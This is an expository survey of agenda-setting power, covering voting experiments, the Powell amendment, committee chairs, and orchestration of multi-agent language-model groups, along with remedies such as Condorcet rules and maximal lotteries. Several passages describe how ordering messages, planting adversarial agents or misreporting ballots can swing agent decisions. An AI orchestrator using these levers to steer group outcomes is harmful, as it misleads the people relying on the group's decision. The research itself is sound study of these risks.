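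In the version with two rounds, the third student's weak position can be hard to see. If both proposals fail, the third student gets 90% of the prize and each of the two proposers gets 5%. But if the first proposal fails, the second proposer can offer the first proposer 5%, keep 95% and leave the third student with nothing. The third student should therefore accept almost any offer in the first round, and the first proposer should be able to keep nearly the whole prize.

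Among Irvine students who offered a share to only one partner in the two-round game, almost two-thirds mistakenly chose the second proposer, who is in the stronger position. Caltech students made this mistake in 12% of such offers.

First proposers took less than theory predicts in every version of the game. When everyone knew the next proposer in advance, the predicted share was 95% in the one-round game and 100% in the longer ones. The average share in accepted offers was always below 75%, and it was lower in games with more rounds. In the three-round games it was about 50% at Caltech and between 41% and 44% at Irvine. Even 41% is more than an equal third, so proposing first still had some value.

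Agranov and colleagues also found that accepted first offers more often split the prize equally, either among all three students or between two of them, in three-round games than in one-round games. The proportion rose from 22% to 52% at Caltech and from 13% to 81% at Irvine. General kindness can't explain the increase, since the same kinds of students made selfish offers in one-round games. In those games, 86% of proposals at Caltech split the prize between only the proposer and the weaker partner, with the proposer keeping 77% on average.

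Part of the reason was how the other students voted. Fairness had no visible effect on their votes in the one-round games, but it did in the three-round games, where a proposer who demanded too much therefore risked rejection. Given those votes, offering a weak partner an equal share was close to the best a proposer could do. Agranov and colleagues suggest that people fall back on equal shares when they can't easily work out what will happen next.

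The experiment doesn't directly test the adaptive setter in the four-option example. That setter makes every proposal and can replace one that has already passed, whereas in the experiment the proposer could change between rounds and the first proposal to pass was final. But both predictions depend on voters working backwards from the last round, and the students became less able or less willing to do so as the number of rounds increased.

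### Chairs who trade favours

In most of these experiments the group had to settle on one option, but a chair can also gain from the order of votes when each proposal passes or fails separately. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees of three vote on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two from each of the others, so everyone gained two points overall if all three passed.

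Purely selfish members should reject all three. Nobody would support someone else's proposal in the last vote, because there would be no later vote in which to return the favour. Members who foresaw this would have no reason to support the second or first proposal either. The payoffs also contain a cycle over packages of proposals. One majority prefers passing the first two to passing none, another prefers passing only the first to passing the first two, and a third prefers passing none to passing only the first.

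In practice, many members voted for early proposals that cost them points, in the hope that others would return the favour.

| Ballot and order | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Secret, chosen by chair | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Open, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Open, chosen by chair | 75% | 51% | 28% |

The figures are the share of votes in favour among members who would lose points if the proposal passed. The rows with random order give the clearest evidence that position mattered, because a computer chose the order and so it could not reflect anyone's strategy. Support fell sharply from the first proposal to the third, especially when members could see who had helped them.

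Chairs took advantage of this. They put their own proposal first 61% of the time, second 31% and last 8%, and they put it first more often as they gained experience. Some members punished chairs for going first, but too weakly to stop them. With secret ballots, the member placed last supported the first proposal 19% of the time when it was the chair's and 48% when it was another ordinary member's. With open ballots, the figures were 60% and 76%.

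Chairs also returned more favours than ordinary members under secret ballots. After their own opening proposal had passed, chairs supported the third proposal 48% of the time, compared with 13% for ordinary members in the same position. Committees with chairs passed more proposals on average, but Fischbacher and Schudy found a statistically significant increase only when the chair's own proposal came second. Each extra proposal passed in this game raised the group's total by two points, but with other payoffs the same exchange of favours could pass proposals that made the group worse off.

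The effect depends on what members know about each other. In Alessandra Casella's *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (2011), the chair again chose the order of a series of yes-or-no votes, but preferences were private and each member had one bonus vote to use. The chair could then use the order to signal to the others which proposals mattered most to the chair. Casella found that the chair's control had only a minor effect on the group's total benefit.

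### The Powell amendment

The most disputed legislative case is a bill in the United States Congress to help states build schools. In 1956, Adam Clayton Powell, a Democratic congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that did not comply with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

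William Riker argued that the amendment killed a bill that would otherwise have passed, and that the three possible outcomes formed a majority cycle.

| Comparison | Winner, according to Riker | What the House did |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill against no bill | Original bill | Never voted on it |
| Amended bill against original bill | Amended bill | Adopted the amendment |
| Amended bill against no bill | No bill | Rejected the amended bill |

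The first row is the least certain. Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* explains that once the House amends a bill, it normally doesn't vote on the original. Riker therefore had to estimate how members would have voted on it, and he assumed that most southern Democrats would have supported school aid without Powell's condition.

Gerry Mackie and several other scholars questioned that assumption. If most southern Democrats opposed the bill, it might have failed even without the amendment. In that case the amendment did not cause the bill's defeat, and there was no cycle.

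Later evidence favours Riker on this point. In 2003 Lawrence Evans and colleagues examined the counts of likely votes that party leaders had made before the debate. They found enough southern Democrats marked "yes" or "leaning yes" to pass the original bill easily. The counts were predictions about a vote that never took place, and some members might have changed their minds. But party leaders had good reason to count accurately, and they made the lists before anyone knew the result.

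A member who opposed all federal aid to schools could vote for the amendment to make the bill easier to defeat. If enough members did so, a majority may have preferred the original bill to the amended one. Assuming the vote counts are accurate, the original would then have been a Condorcet winner, and the amendment would have defeated it without any cycle in members' preferences. The vote counts therefore support the claim that the amendment changed the outcome more strongly than they support the claim that the House had a cycle.

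Supporters of school aid could have saved the bill by voting against the amendment, even if they agreed with it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins suggest that some members didn't do this because they would have had to explain the vote at home. Voters could easily understand a vote against desegregation, but not a plan to defeat the amendment to save the bill. Members may look ahead correctly and still vote sincerely, because the vote matters to people outside the chamber.

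Powell also changed the decision without controlling the whole agenda. He could propose an amendment, and the rules required the House to vote on it before the bill. The result doesn't show that he wanted to defeat school aid. He was a leading supporter of civil rights, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *“Powell Amendment” Blocks Federal Education Bill Over Segregation Issue* records that he repeatedly blocked federal school aid between 1954 and 1965.

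### How often do amendments kill bills?

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004 for similar cases. Of 134 measures that failed on a recorded final vote, 26 had earlier been amended by recorded vote. Those 26 might have failed even without the amendments, so the researchers looked for signs that an amendment had introduced a new issue and split the bill's supporters.

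They used estimates of members' positions on two dimensions, based on their voting records. The two votes should have divided the House along roughly the same line if the amendment only made the bill stronger or weaker, and along different lines if it brought in another issue. For the Powell amendment, the lines differed by about 30 degrees. By these tests, it was the only likely killer amendment, and seven others were possible. After examining the debates and circumstances of those seven, the researchers identified four more that seemed to fit.

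Five cases in 52 years suggest that successful killer amendments are rare, but the search could not find all of them. Until the early 1970s, the House did not record votes on amendments at the stage where it debated most of them. Leaders may also keep a bill off the floor because they expect an amendment to kill it, which leaves no votes to study.

In an older case, Congress voted on a bill to fund the College of William and Mary both with and without an amendment about race, a comparison that is missing for Powell's amendment. The amendment defeated the bill, and Congress voted on the original version two months later. All five killer amendments that scholars had identified before this search, including Powell's, concerned race. They may therefore be better evidence about unusually charged issues, on which members feared their voters, than about amendments in general.

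### Are committee chairs powerful?

Committee chairs in Congress help decide which bills move forward, so their influence is another possible sign of agenda control. Simply comparing chairs with other members would be misleading, because influential members may be more likely to become chairs. Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, instead compared the same members at times when they held different positions. They measured members' effectiveness at making laws, the campaign contributions they received, and how much their attention seemed to be worth to lobbyists.

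*The power of committee chairs* reports that ordinary committee seats generally added little influence, while chairs mattered more than scholars had thought. *Congressional committee membership is less important than previously thought* (2016), an earlier account of the same researchers' work on federal spending, describes the same contrast. The result for ordinary seats is surprising because members compete hard to join the most important committees. If influence came mainly from belonging to the group that drafts a bill, ordinary members should have gained much more.

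The comparison rules out the explanation that chairs were more influential people all along. It doesn't isolate the effect of controlling the agenda, because a new chair also gains staff, information and public attention. Curry's *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* suggests that these other advantages may matter. Curry interviewed congressional staff and studied every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. By then, House leaders often bypassed the procedures that had let committees block or shape bills, but committees could still influence other members through their specialised knowledge.

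Oregon's school budgets provide a better test of procedure outside the laboratory than Congress does, because school districts lost much of their power when the state changed the default. No similar change separates a congressional chair's control of the agenda from the other advantages of the job.

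## Who sets the agenda in groups of AI agents, and does it change the outcome?

Researchers can rerun a discussion between AI agents with a different speaking order, voting rule or summariser and compare the results, which they can't do with a congressional vote. Such experiments have found that these choices can change what the agents decide. Most used questions with right answers, so they are better evidence of how these choices affect accuracy than of how they affect decisions among agents with conflicting goals.

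### Where the power sits

Many early systems left the decision to one agent. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems built on language models. In 22 of them a single agent, called something like "leader", "judge" or "commander", had the final say, and in one more a small group did. Another 13 used plurality voting, a category in which the paper included majority voting and unanimous consensus. One system maximised a payoff set from outside, and 15 had no collective decision or didn't specify one. None of the systems that voted used ranked ballots, so no one could have detected a cycle from their records.

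Single deciders are still common. Motger and colleagues found 151 debate designs in studies from 2023 to 2025. The agents decided together in 52.3% of them, and a judge decided in 39.1%. Another 4% combined the two, usually by calling in a judge when the agents couldn't agree. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because Motger and colleagues counted only systems whose agents debate.

Even when agents vote together, others may control what they see and when they speak. In 17.2% of the designs a leader managed the discussion, and in 21.9% an agent summarised it. In one system, the leader also chose which contributions went forward.

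In Kaesberg's framework, a language model invents a persona for each agent before the discussion starts, and so chooses the voters. The developer's settings fix the order in which they speak. In one format, the agents can talk only to a moderator, who is the only one who sees every message. If the group decides by consensus instead of voting, the last agent writes the final answer once enough agents in a row have agreed.

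A more recent system, *ORCH* (2026), sends a question to three agents from different companies, which analyse it separately. A merger then combines their answers into one decision. In other systems, a controller can call the vote, as in *Consilience*, or a fixed order of roles settles ties, as in the tutoring system.

### One offer and three votes

Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) is the most direct test of proposal power. (He is not the Ali who co-wrote the theorem on adaptive setters.) In his games, three copies of one language model each represented a group, and each was told to get the best payoff for its group. One copy, the proposer, chose the final offer. All three then voted on it, and if it failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

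The first study used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 18 games with eight plans each. The groups' interests agreed in six games and conflicted in the other 12, where exactly one plan would have left all three groups better off than the fallback. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two agents made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. Each game ran under majority rule and under unanimity. Under each rule, one version of the last stage showed only the plans the agents had named, and another also showed their messages. The 12 conflict games produced 24 final offers under each rule.

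| Rule | Offers that passed | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 of 24 | Two groups, at the third's expense |
| Unanimity | 2 of 24 | All three groups |

When interests aligned, the best plan passed every time under both voting rules. Across all 18 games, the worst-off group received about five points more (on a scale from 0 to 100) under unanimity. Showing the messages did not clearly change how much proposers conceded.

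Almost all of the protection that unanimity gave the groups came from letting them refuse bad offers. Under this rule, proposers put the compromise to a final vote in only two of 24 cases, and the other agents never named it in their 24 counteroffers. Most of these games therefore ended with the fallback, even though a plan that would have helped everyone was on the list.

Fuad Ali then checked whether proposers would find the compromise with some help. He replayed the same discussions, told the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan and how many votes it needed, and told it to assume that agents vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, proposers offered the compromise nine times, up from once without the help. These offers never went to a vote.

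### Counting who would gain

The later studies did include votes. They used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, in simpler games with four plans and a unanimity rule. The proposer's favourite plan always hurt one group, and that group's agent could publicly request another plan before the proposer made its offer. Two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three votes, but only one also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. One game had these payoffs:

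| Payoff to | P1 | P2 | P3 (fallback) | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's group | 51 | 77 | 41 | 57 |
| Requesting agent's group | 58 | 33 | 42 | 47 |
| Third agent's group | 60 | 71 | 42 | 50 |
| Number of groups that gain | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The requesting agent asked for P1. Both copies of the proposer offered P2 anyway, the requesting agent voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended up with 41 points but could have had 57 from P4, which the other two also had reason to accept.

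In 60 such games, the number that ended in an agreement good for all three groups rose from six without the counts to 31 with them, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 58.5). The rise was larger in an earlier set of 60 games, from one to 37, but the counts in that set came with an extra reminder about the three votes, which may have contributed.

The proposers apparently failed to work out, or to act on, how the other agents would vote. The voters followed their groups' interests. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the agent whose group stood to lose rejected all 83 of the others. Qwen could also read the payoffs without much difficulty. In a screening test, it had found the plan with its own highest payoff in 11 of 12 cases and voted correctly in all 12.

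Even 31 of 60 is a modest result, about what random choice would produce, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The requesting agent asked for such a plan in all 60 games, so putting every request to a vote would have done better. The counts may also have worked without the proposer reasoning about votes, since it could choose a plan marked "3".

In theory, a proposer that can make only one offer gets the plan it likes best among those the others will accept, which here is P4. The copies without counts offered the equivalent plan in only two of 60 games, and the copies with counts offered it in 14. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, officials with the same kind of power use a bad default to win a large budget, but the Qwen proposers mostly ended up with the default.

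These games test the power to propose, and the game in the table has no cycle. P2 would beat each of the other plans by two votes to one, so it is a Condorcet winner. In each study, one model played every role. Only Qwen's counts were tested with votes, and only under unanimity. A proposer from another developer, or a stronger model, might predict the votes better.

### Agents that speak for people

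Some agents negotiate for a person, who can tell them how to behave. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied how such instructions change an agent's influence. Each agent interviewed a simulated person and then discussed a policy with the other agents. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, redrafted the policy after each round, and its last draft became the group's decision.

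The researchers first asked for written rules on governing swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the Policy Writer stopped at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed. The simulated people were also easy to satisfy, perhaps because a general statement can please people who would disagree about its details.

To create real conflict, Anthis and colleagues next had the agents divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. They measured a person's influence by how much the final budget overlapped with the one that person wanted. If a person wanted to divide the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group gave each priority 25%, the overlap would be 80%.

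The researchers ran 5,947 discussions and varied six factors at random.

| Factor | Effect on the person's influence |
|---|---|
| Longer messages | More |
| Less cooperative behaviour | More |
| Stating preferences as numbers | More, but less so if the agent exaggerated them |
| Speaking later | More |
| Model behind the agent | Most with Claude Opus 5, least with Mistral Large |
| Logical arguments instead of personal stories | No clear effect |

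A second experiment with five Gemini models found the same effects for instructions and speaking order, and smaller differences between models. Someone who knows to ask for long, stubborn, numerical messages therefore gets more of what they want than someone with equally strong views who doesn't. Whoever runs the system can even out some of these advantages, or hand them out, by limiting message length, setting the speaking order and choosing the models.

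The Policy Writer's power is harder to judge. A budget divided between four priorities can vary in three dimensions, so some majority would usually prefer a different division. But the agents never voted on alternative budgets, so the outcome depended on how the Policy Writer weighed their messages. The Policy Writer was always the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and another model might have given less weight to long messages or to the last speaker.

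Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three procedures: taking part themselves in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to represent them, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. People liked taking part themselves best and the single model least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap between the two in satisfaction and 82% in perceived fairness. These ratings don't show that the agents had equal influence. The students in Plott and Merlob's experiment also considered their procedure fair, although its designer had arranged it to produce a particular result.

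### Speaking last

The advantage of speaking later also appears in debates about questions with right answers. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. All the agents answered at the same time, so their order affected only where each answer appeared in the text the others read.

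Putting the agents with correct answers last raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on both a logic task and a geometry task. For GPT-4o mini, the gains were 3.2 to 4 points. The agents, their prompts and their first answers didn't have to change.

The researchers could do this only because they already knew the right answers, so the result indicates how much an informed orchestrator could gain from ordering the messages. An orchestrator could presumably also make a wrong answer win by putting it last. Zhang and colleagues tested how far this might go by listing 40 correct answers and then adding incorrect ones after them. Under the most favourable conditions, half as many incorrect answers were enough to reverse the outcome.

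Another method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It puts last the agent whose answer agrees most with the others. On the logic task, this raised accuracy by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and by 2 points for GPT-4o mini. The method gives extra weight to an answer that is already popular, which may help when most agents are right. But among agents with different goals, it would strengthen the largest faction.

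A developer may set this order without meaning to, since any program that pastes several messages into one prompt has to put them in some order. Motger and colleagues found that agents debate by speaking in turn in 42.4% of designs, but that researchers seldom control or report the order. They warn that early speakers may anchor the discussion. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, as did Anthis and colleagues, though both could be true in different systems. Kaesberg also describes earlier work by Yang and colleagues in which the order of the possible answers affected how language models voted.

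### Voting first

When agents can see earlier votes, the first vote gains influence. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, an agent could submit a new answer or vote for an existing one. A new answer cancelled all earlier votes, so any agent could reopen the decision. The agents worked at their own pace, and the developer's settings didn't fix who voted first.

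The researchers used a set of graduate-level science questions and changed one feature at a time. By default, agents saw neither the votes so far nor which model had written each answer.

| What the agents could see | First answer to receive a vote won | No answer had a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither votes nor authors | 54.1% | 14.1% |
| Votes so far | 67.8% | |
| Authors | | 23.2% |

The first answer to receive a vote often won even when votes were hidden, perhaps because good answers attract votes early. Visible votes can explain only the rise to 67.8%. In the logs, some agents gave an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it. An orchestrator that showed the votes and chose which agent voted first could use this tendency to favour an option, much as conformity can decide whose ranking a group adopts.

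Agents were more likely to vote for their own answers when they could see who wrote each one. GPT-5 voted for itself 88.4% of the time, up from 81%, and its answers won 40.9% of questions instead of 29.8%. Votes also split more often, which gave more power to the tie-breaking rule. That rule follows the order in which the developer listed the agents. The order could have decided at most 23.2% of questions, because some split votes still have a winner, as when one answer gets two votes and two rivals get one each.

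Tian and colleagues measured how these changes affected the voting, but not whether the group gave more correct answers. With the default settings, the group answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, slightly more than its best member. At least one agent had the right answer to 95.5% of the questions, so a better way of choosing among the agents' answers could in principle have added up to eight percentage points.

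The advantage of speaking last in the debates is compatible with the advantage of voting first here, since the procedures differed. Agents in the debates read every message before answering, whereas here each vote changed what the next voter saw. Among the three releases, the best place in the order also depended on the procedure.

### Reporting the votes

Whoever tells a deciding agent what the others think can change its decision. Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of a model rank the possible answers to test questions. An eleventh copy then read the ballots and decided. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4 got 82.1% right in this role, almost the same as counting first choices. When it read random ballots instead, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, below the 75.6% of a copy that answered without seeing any ballots. GPT-3.5 fell from 64.7% to 36.9%. These false ballots favoured no answer, and a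 program that invented ballots for one option might do more damage.

Choosing which agents to consult has a similar effect. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent decide after reading the opinions of five others, some of which were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models resisted one or two such agents, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

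The deciding agent also made more mistakes when the only deliberately wrong opinion among the five grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. This fits Anthis and colleagues' finding that long messages had an advantage. Ko and colleagues put the opinions in random order, so the order didn't cause the effect, but they used older models.

The method of choosing can matter even when nobody changes or misreports the answers. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared several ways of picking one answer from the same eight candidates. Combining a judge's ranking with vote counts recovered correct answers that were in the minority. But when correct answers clearly outnumbered the others, letting the judge choose was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than voting. A developer who can choose between a judge and a vote after seeing the candidates can therefore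 sometimes determine which answer is selected.

### Writing the final text

A vote doesn't always settle the wording of the decision. In Tian and colleagues' system, the winning agent reads all the answers and the reasons for the votes, then writes a new final answer that the others don't vote on. This is probably harmless when the answer is one of four letters, but a policy or a plan leaves more room for the writer to change what the group chose.

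Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that drafting with language models shifts agenda power from the organiser to the model. The organiser has less power because people can state their views in their own words instead of choosing from the organiser's list. But the model that combines those views determines which points to stress and which compromises to make, which Blair and Larson call "a new form of agenda control". Their examples include the Habermas Machine, which drafts several group statements from people's opinions and then holds a vote between them. Even if the voting rule is fair, people can choose only among those drafts.

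Blair and Larson propose building the statement a few characters or a word at a time, with a language model standing in for each person. At each step, every model estimates how well each possible continuation fits the views of the person it represents. In one of their examples, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear.

| Statement begins "We should" and continues | Solar supporter's score | Nuclear supporter's score |
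|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One version of the method picks the statement whose lower score is highest, which here is the diverse portfolio. Anyone can see from the scores why it won. In Blair and Larson's tests, the least satisfied person's stand-in gave this version's statements higher scores than those from other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

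The program can't score every possible statement, so it still leaves the drafting model some power. It considers a limited number of continuations at each step, and these may be the ones a base language model rates most likely. A statement the base model never produces can't win, however much everyone would like it. The stand-ins may also misrepresent what people want. Blair and Larson make a good case that drafting gives a model power, but they don't measure how often a different drafting model would change the group's decision.

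### Do the agents look ahead?

Many results about agenda control assume that voters work out what each ballot will lead to. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* tests a simpler skill. A model receives its own ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and must find a ballot that gives it a better result than an honest one. The elections are small enough for a computer to check every possible ballot and determine whether a better one exists.

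In half of the benchmark's 600 elections, a voter can gain by casting a dishonest ballot. The paper reports no results for language models, only baselines for judging them later. A voter who is always honest never gains, while one who picks a valid ballot at random gains in 22% of the elections where it is possible. The random voter also votes dishonestly in 93% of the elections where nothing can be gained, so a model's success rate alone wouldn't show that it was reasoning.

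The closest results the paper cites come from AI systems other than language models. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. Strategic voting was relatively easy for the networks under the Borda count and relatively hard under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. These networks learned from practice, so their success doesn't show whether a language model could do the same from a written description.

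Even good results on the benchmark wouldn't show that agents can look ahead through a series of votes, because each of its elections has one ballot and the model knows how everyone else has voted. In the four-option example, voters have to predict one another's later votes and, if the setter adapts, the setter's later proposals. Fuad Ali's proposers had to predict only one round of votes and mostly failed, though they were proposing rather than voting.

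If agents don't look ahead, a fixed agenda protects them less than it should in theory. In the four-option example, the agenda setter would get w instead of x.

Poor foresight could weaken the setter as well. Even an adaptive setter has to predict which options would pass in the current vote, and the Qwen proposers often got these predictions wrong. A language model acting as orchestrator might therefore waste power that an ordinary program would use, because the program can read the agents' rankings and count the votes for each possible proposal.

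### A test with a known cycle

None of the experiments described here gave AI agents a known majority cycle and then changed the order of the votes. A simple test could assign three agents the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB for the three releases, then have them vote between two releases and again between the winner and the third. Theory predicts a different winner for each choice of first pair, and the predicted winner also depends on whether the agents look ahead.

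| First vote | Winner then faces | Sincere agents choose | Agents that look ahead choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| B against C | A | A | C |

An experimenter could run each schedule many times, first with secret votes and then with votes after a discussion. If the winner changed with the schedule as in one of the last two columns, the order of the votes would be deciding the outcome, and the matching column would show how the agents voted. If the same release won under every schedule, the agents would not be following their assigned rankings in either of these ways. Comparing the secret votes with those after discussion would then show whether the discussion was the reason.

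## Which procedures limit the agenda setter, and at what cost?

A setter can exploit the order of votes only if the agents vote in sequence. If they instead submit full rankings and a program applies one fixed rule to those rankings, the order of votes stops mattering, but somebody has to choose the rule.

### Full rankings and a fixed rule

Suppose nine agents review releases A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB.

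| Comparison | Winner | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | 7 to 2 | 5 |
| B against C | B | 6 to 3 | 3 |
| C against A | C | 5 to 4 | 1 |

These majorities form a cycle, so if the agents voted sincerely on one pair at a time, an agenda setter could make any of the three releases win by introducing it last.

A Condorcet completion rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise applies a further principle. A common principle is to drop the narrowest defeat in the cycle, which here is A's defeat by C. That leaves A ahead of B and B ahead of C, so A wins. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax all give this result with three options and no ties, though they can disagree when there are more options.

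Instant-runoff voting gives a different result from the same rankings. It eliminates B, which only two agents rank first. Those two rank C next, so C beats A by five votes to four.

Both rules treat all agents alike and all options alike, and an orchestrator could defend either. If it had already seen the rankings, it could choose between A and C by choosing the rule. That is less power than a setter has over pairwise votes, because neither rule elects B. The group can remove this power by fixing the rule before anyone submits a ranking.

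Even then, the setter may control the list of options. If the setter leaves B off the list, C beats A and wins under both rules, although B would have lost under both. The group therefore also needs a rule about who can add or remove options.

A fixed rule can also reward insincere rankings. Dropping the narrowest defeat elects A, the last choice of the two agents who rank the releases BCA. If they report CBA instead, C beats both rivals by five votes to four and wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that uses no chance and can elect any of three or more options will sometimes let a voter gain by misreporting, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

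Full rankings also take more work. An evaluator that compares twenty patches in pairs must make 190 comparisons, or 380 if it sees each pair in both orders.

### Choosing by lottery

Another approach is to choose a release at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. A maximal lottery takes these probabilities from a game in which two players each name a release at the same time. If a majority prefers one release to the other, the player who named it wins that majority's margin from the other player. A player who always named A would lose to one who named C, so a good player has to randomize. The lottery uses the probabilities that no opponent can beat on average.

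The player names releases A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who names A, the player loses five points by naming B and wins one by naming C, so expected gains and losses balance when c = 5b. They balance against an opponent who names B when 5a = 3c, and against one who names C when a = 3b. Since the probabilities add up to one, a = 3/9, b = 1/9 and c = 5/9.

C has the best chance in the lottery even though its majority is the narrowest. It is the only release that beats A, and it does so by a single vote, so the lottery must put a lot of weight on C to offset B's five-vote loss to A. Dropping the narrowest defeat would have elected A every time, whereas the lottery picks A only one time in three. A lottery that ignored the margins would give each release a one-third chance, so someone also has to choose which lottery to use.

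Maximal lotteries limit some kinds of agenda control. They always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. If a setter adds an exact copy of an option, the original and the copy share the original's probability, and the other options keep theirs.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested whether a lottery could also resist the addition of an irrelevant option. They trained small language models on the simulated colour preferences of five people. With only red and blue as options, three people preferred blue, and the models learned to answer "blue". The researchers then added green, which all five people liked less than red. A model trained in the usual way, to maximise a single score for each answer, switched to red, while a model trained to approximate a maximal lottery still answered "blue".

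The usual method switched because it behaves like a Borda count. The two people who preferred red ranked blue below green. This lowered blue's score, and red won by seven points to six. When three people had cyclic preferences, the usual method chose one colour arbitrarily, while the lottery method chose each colour about a third of the time.

The lottery method used here belongs to a family that includes Nash learning from human feedback, in which two models compete to produce the answer that more people prefer. These methods give minorities a share of the answers only in some cases. Liu and colleagues proved that a fully trained model of this kind varies its answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other in a majority vote between the two. If one answer beats every other by only 51% to 49%, the model still gives it every time.

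Maximal lotteries can also rank AI systems. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied one to LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model beat it in the combined votes. But for the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time.

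A small change in who votes can therefore greatly change the lottery. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both rivals, while the preferences of Spanish-speaking users form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. With the example's margins, the lottery always picks model 1 if English speakers cast 51% of the votes, but picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each if they cast 49%.

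Their remedy is a lottery over models that does as well as possible under the least favourable mix of users. On LMArena, it spread its weight over four models and raised the lowest win rate among the language groups, but did modestly worse for the groups that were already best served. Somebody still has to decide how to divide the users into groups and how large a shift in the mix to guard against. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate lottery for each task or user group. It adds a penalty term that stops small errors in the estimated preferences from causing sudden jumps in the lottery, but someone also has to choose the size of the penalty.

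For a single decision, the lottery's main drawback is that it is unpredictable. The company could run the same nine agents twice and ship different releases, and one time in nine it would ship B, even though seven agents prefer A. The guarantee that no option beats the lottery on average applies only before the draw. Afterwards, a majority will prefer some other release to the one drawn, so the group still needs a commit rule to prevent it from reopening the choice. As with symmetric ties, anyone who can repeat the draw can control the outcome.

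### Sharing the right to propose

A group can also weaken the setter by letting others make proposals. David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of this in 1989. In their model, members divide a fixed prize by majority vote. A randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round, and the first proposal to pass is final.

With three equal members who don't mind waiting, each can expect one-third of the prize if the current proposal fails. The proposer needs one other vote, so it offers one member a third, gives the other nothing and keeps two-thirds. Every member has the same chance of proposing, so their expected shares are equal, but the actual split is very unequal. As the group grows, the proposer's share falls, but only towards one-half. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), a set of notes on the model, gives the proposer's share as 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n) for n members, where δ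 is the value of receiving the prize one round later as a fraction of its value now.

The right to propose must also be unpredictable. In theory, a proposer can keep the whole prize when everyone knows who will propose next, as they would if a developer had the agents take turns in a published order because it might seem fairer. Partial information also helps the proposer. Agranov and colleagues calculate that the first proposer's expected share in a three-round game is 55/72, or about 76%, if members learn one round ahead the name of one person who won't propose next. In their experiments, however, first proposers in three-round games got no more when the next proposer was easier to predict.

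*Amendments* reduce the proposer's share further but cause delay. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, study a version in which another member, chosen at random, either endorses a proposal and sends it to a vote or replaces it with a new one. In their model, with three very patient members, the proposer offers one partner three-sevenths of the prize and keeps four-sevenths. The partner endorses this proposal if chosen to respond, but the third member, who would get nothing, replaces it, so half of all proposals never reach a vote.

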